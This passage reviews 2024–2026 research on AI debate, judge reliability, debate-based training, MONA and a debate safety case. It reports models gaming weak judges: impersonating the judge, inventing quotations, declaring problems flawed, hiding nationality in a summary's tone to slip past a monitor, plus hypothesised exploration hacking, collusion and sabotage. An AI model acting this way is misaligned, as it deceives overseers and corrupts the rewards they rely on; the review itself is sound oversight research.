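In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a way to predict when prompted debate will work. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles, and the judge could see everything. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. Both then made their case, and a weaker judge ruled the solution correct or incorrect. They compared debate with open consultancy, which is a fairer test than making a consultant defend answers it thinks are wrong.

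Debate raised scores by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference for the other two. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two it was no better, so it could do little to help the judge. Judges in the successful pairs usually checked the critic's claims themselves, while the others tended to summarise them. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed under consultancy, but in only 16–31% of those under debate.

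The successful judges became less likely to approve wrong solutions. The whole gain came from the critic's opening message, and the later rebuttals added nothing, much as extra rounds had not helped in 2024. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable. Still, the pattern fits the 2024 results on closed tasks, where debate hurt both the weakest judge and the judge that was as strong as the debaters.

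The adversarial format may make debate less effective when the models are honest. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two disagreeing models look for the point that caused their disagreement and change their minds. On expert-level questions, weaker judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method, compared with 49.2% with debate between fixed positions. But Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow instructions and reason reliably, whereas debate is meant to work even when one model is trying to mislead the judge.

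### Human and model judges compared

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people and models as judges of 100 factual disputes about science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. One dispute was over whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them. Each judge chose between two statements, read a three-round debate and then chose again.

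The study collected 507 human judgements across five experiments, and the main debate result comes from 92 of them. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). About 21% of people switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4% switched from the true one to the false one. Among 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

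Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The debate group started below that partly because about half of its members held a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Those members' accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. With only 92 people, the overall figure of 57.6% also has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. These results are decent evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but they only weakly support the claim that it makes people reliable judges.

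Majority voting, which Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018, helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate in threes, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did. The contrast in the paper's title may therefore reflect what the judges already knew as much as how well they follow an argument.

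### What prompted debates leave out

The debaters in all these tests were models that had not been trained to win debates, but the theory's guarantees apply only once debaters have learned to do well against the judge. Developers had tuned the models in the 2024 study to be honest, which may have made them poor liars and so made debate look safer than it is. But an untrained honest debater may miss flaws that it could learn to find, so the tests could also understate what debate can do.

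Experiments with prompted debaters measure how often a judge errs on the arguments models make without being trained to win debates. A weakness in the judge that affects one verdict in fifty in these experiments could affect many more once training rewards debaters for exploiting it.

Rebuttals may matter more in training too. Once a false claim is in the transcript, a second or third round may do little to change the verdict. But a debater that keeps losing when its opponent exposes such claims might stop making them. Only an experiment that lets debaters learn from their losses could detect this. Elasky and colleagues point out that better verdicts don't guarantee a better model. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues called training debaters on the judge's verdicts the most immediate next step, and hoped it would improve both the judge's accuracy and the debaters' own skill at the task.

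## Training models through debate

In August 2026, the Amplified Oversight team published the kind of training experiment it had been planning since 2024. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had already trained models to argue assigned sides about a text the judge couldn't see, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and the judge's verdicts became more accurate. In the team's experiment, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and nine co-authors asked instead whether a model gives better answers when debate verdicts supply its reward, and whether those answers stay good as training continues. They compared debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model supplies the reward without seeing an opponent's arguments.

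### One step of training

The model in training, called the policy, is in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that does not change during training.

In each debate, the policy first plays Alice. She gets a problem like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. She reasons in private and then writes a solution with a final answer. The same policy, with a different prompt, then plays Bob. He reads the problem and her written solution, reasons in private and writes a criticism of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times, independently, on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she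 gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

The policy learns both roles, Alice and Bob, with a single set of weights. For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random, keeps any earlier turn fixed and has the policy write several versions of that turn. It then continues the debate from each version to a verdict and shifts the policy towards the versions that received higher rewards. About half of each batch therefore trains Alice and half trains Bob.

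As in the 2018 proposal, only Alice's opening answer matters after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore accept that Bob may argue falsely against a correct solution, provided that Alice's answers improve. They expect future developers to use their current models to judge the next generation, because people can't read task attempts millions of tokens (word fragments) long. People would instead write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

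In the RLAIF runs, the judge saw only Alice's solution. A further run trained a model with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares each final answer with the known one. The other runs used the known answers only for measurement. The team wants to use debate for tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research. If a key existed, a developer would train on it directly, so RLVR gives a rough upper limit on the other methods' performance.

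By itself, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, which were kept out of training. The policy started slightly below that level and quickly passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

### Accuracy and the judge's reliability

To find out whether the policy was fooling the judge, the team tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

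MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose Alice gets 75 of 100 answers right. One judge accepts 70 of the right answers and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Another accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Both judges are 75% accurate, but the first has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.19 and the second 0.38, because the first accepts nearly every answer. The team counted a fall in MCC during training as reward hacking.

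Under RLAIF, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Alice's accuracy rose at first, peaked and then declined. With debate, MCC took much longer to fall, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training method | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% |

Before rounding, debate gained 2.11 points over RLAIF and RLVR gained 4.67, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR. That percentage is rough because the RLVR figure comes from one run. If RLVR's true peak were 75.9%, the bottom of its estimated range, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. The team's statistical model gives a 99.9% probability that debate has a higher peak than RLAIF, but the researchers acknowledge that the model is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem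 as independent.

The researchers consider the plateau more important than the two-point difference. They had to check answers against the key to find the RLAIF peak. A developer without a key would see only the rising reward and could easily train past the peak, losing much of the accuracy gained. Comparing peaks therefore favors RLAIF, since it assumes that someone knows when to stop training.

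Learning was also slower with debate, partly because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Slower learning alone could delay hacking, so it may account for some of debate's advantage at any given step. It less easily explains the higher peak or the difference in what Alice learned to do.

When trained without an opponent, Alice learned to insert commentary while posing as the judge or Bob. About 90% of her answers contained such commentary after 30% of training, and almost all did after 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Late in the debate runs, Alice no longer impersonated anyone, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

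Hacking also seems to spread easily from one problem to another. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, accuracy on new problems was much worse under RLVR, but the ability to persuade the judge carried over much better. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few hackable problems in a training set could do disproportionate harm.

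### A weaker judge and misleading prompts

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Under RLAIF, Alice hacked this judge faster than the normal one. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice answer his criticism helped further. With this rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did without one. Early tests with the normal judge found no benefit from a rebuttal, much as extra rounds had not helped in the tests with prompted models.

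The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. With the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Alice's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, but neither debater had learned to argue the way the team hoped.

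In another test, the researchers prompted Alice to give wrong answers. At first she complied, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. Training soon overrode the prompt, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as without it, under both RLAIF and debate. The researchers also told Bob to steer the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. He invented errors throughout training and made the judge less reliable, but Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as without the instruction. As the researchers acknowledge, a prompt is a mild test, because a model can drop an instruction far more easily than a goal it has learned.

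Several simpler remedies failed. The team had the judge choose between two solutions, hoping it would spot a wrong solution by comparing it with a correct one, but Alice hacked this judge faster than the ordinary judge. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply. Debate did no better than RLAIF when it allowed draws or when the critic did not learn.

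### The critic's advantage

Bob needed strict limits. In early runs without a word limit, his criticisms grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long responses. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Bob has a built-in advantage because he sees Alice's solution before writing, while she has to prepare for any attack.

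The word limits stabilised training, but they may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limits, Bob used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution. He also raised quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded, because his reward came only from Alice losing.

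To see whether Bob could do better, the team trained him using known answers, with a fixed model writing the solutions. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Elasky and colleagues had found that prompted debate helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge. Bob's slow progress suggests that this ability is of limited use if the critic's arguments don't sway the judge, or if the judge's votes are too noisy to learn from.

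In 2024, Shah and colleagues planned to train model judges to imitate human judges better before training the debaters. The 2026 experiment instead kept the judge frozen. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of debate, but it left in place the judge's faults, which caused many of the problems in the transcripts.

The choice of task also limits the conclusions, because competition mathematics has definite answers and a judge may find a plausible falsehood much harder to spot in a question of taste or values. The rules reduced debate's theoretical advantage, because exposing one flaw did not settle the debate. The judge had to rule on the final answer, which can be right despite a flawed step, so it might still have to solve the problem itself after finding a flaw. Debate also needs more training steps and more complex software than RLAIF, and separate models for Alice and Bob would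 double the memory needed for the weights.

### Two studies that point to the critic

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Their solver also became more accurate, but their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with a solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

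Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the difference mainly to the task. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model and judge could already handle well, and the DeepMind team thinks this led them to weaken the model by restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind policy still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. The task may explain part of the difference, but the DeepMind team's own runs without word limits went wrong in a similar way, so the tight limits on Bob may matter as much as the harder problems.

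Gould and colleagues (2026) at the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training without changing any model weights. For each question in programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, they generated 50 solutions, and 50 criticisms of each solution. They then calculated what would happen if each side drew several of its attempts and submitted the one the judge rated best for that side.

Selecting solutions against the judge alone sometimes raised the win rate while lowering accuracy, a pattern typical of reward hacking. Adding a critic reduced this problem. Selecting the most effective criticism was not significantly better than using an ordinary one, which casts doubt on whether the critic needs to learn. In the DeepMind team's early runs, however, a critic that did not learn failed to beat RLAIF.

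The DeepMind team responds that debate's main benefit emerges during training. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show a model learning a trick on one question and using it on others. They also applied much less pressure than a full training run does, and an ordinary critic may cope with that pressure but fail later. Their main analysis covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from a better critic. Carro and colleagues credit the DeepMind experiment with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, but they still consider exploitation of the judge an open problem.

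### MONA, a different route

Debate is meant to help the overseer recognise bad behaviour. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop the model from learning plans that the overseer can't follow. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), applies to tasks with several steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, training chooses the first action to maximise

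r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. An early action that sets up a later cheat therefore pays off. MONA replaces all the later terms with a single approval score, A₁, so that training maximises r₁ + A₁. The score is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens next. The model can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step in advance.

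In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. Then it accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time.

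Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its later decision on the tone. The monitor did not detect this. The model's score rose above the highest score possible without knowing the nationality, and fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. With MONA, the rewards at each step were the same, but the reward for the decision no longer influenced how the model wrote the summary. The model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

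The approval has to be a forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based it on the decision a frozen model made after reading the summary, the hidden signals returned.

MONA's drawback is that the model can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend it for current systems, whose reward hacks developers can probably still detect and fix. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user, so they suggest combining it with scalable oversight. MONA and debate complement each other in principle, because Alice's hacks in the debate experiment mostly took place within a single solution, where MONA offers no protection.

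### What a safety case would still need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The setting here is an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman agent for AI research. The agent might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. It works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, then the company resets the data centre.

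The developer must first show that training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play. Training could stall for ordinary reasons, or a model could deliberately avoid trying certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Two models that already shared a bad aim might collude instead of trying to win. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking and call this a major gap.

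The DeepMind experiment offers only a little evidence here. The team matched versions of Alice against versions of Bob from nearby points in training. Alice seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training and Bob after about 25%, with no sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. But training can settle on a strategy that isn't the best one, and Bob's success at classifying solutions suggests he could have become a better critic.

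Best play must also lead to correct answers in all but a small, known share of cases. This requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, arguments that survive small errors, and judges without large systematic biases. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest of these requirements to meet. They suggest testing judges on questions with known answers, but a judge that does well on those questions may not do well on others. The judge in the DeepMind experiment would fail the requirement on bias, since Bob could win almost every debate simply by writing more.

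The agent's error rate also has to stay low during deployment. For this, the sketch relies on continuing to debate the agent's actions and retrain it, which the DeepMind experiment did not test.

Finally, the few remaining errors must not be enough to cause unacceptable harm. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with a 1% error rate will take about ten bad ones. The developer would have to assume that the agent chose those ten to do as much damage as possible, and show that sabotage would require more than ten. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from adding up across sessions, but copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating.

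Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques support a strong argument of this kind. Even a successful argument would cover only settings that can tolerate a few bad actions. If a single bad action could cause a catastrophe, retraining afterwards would be too late, so the developer would need separate evidence that the model's good behavior was not limited to training.
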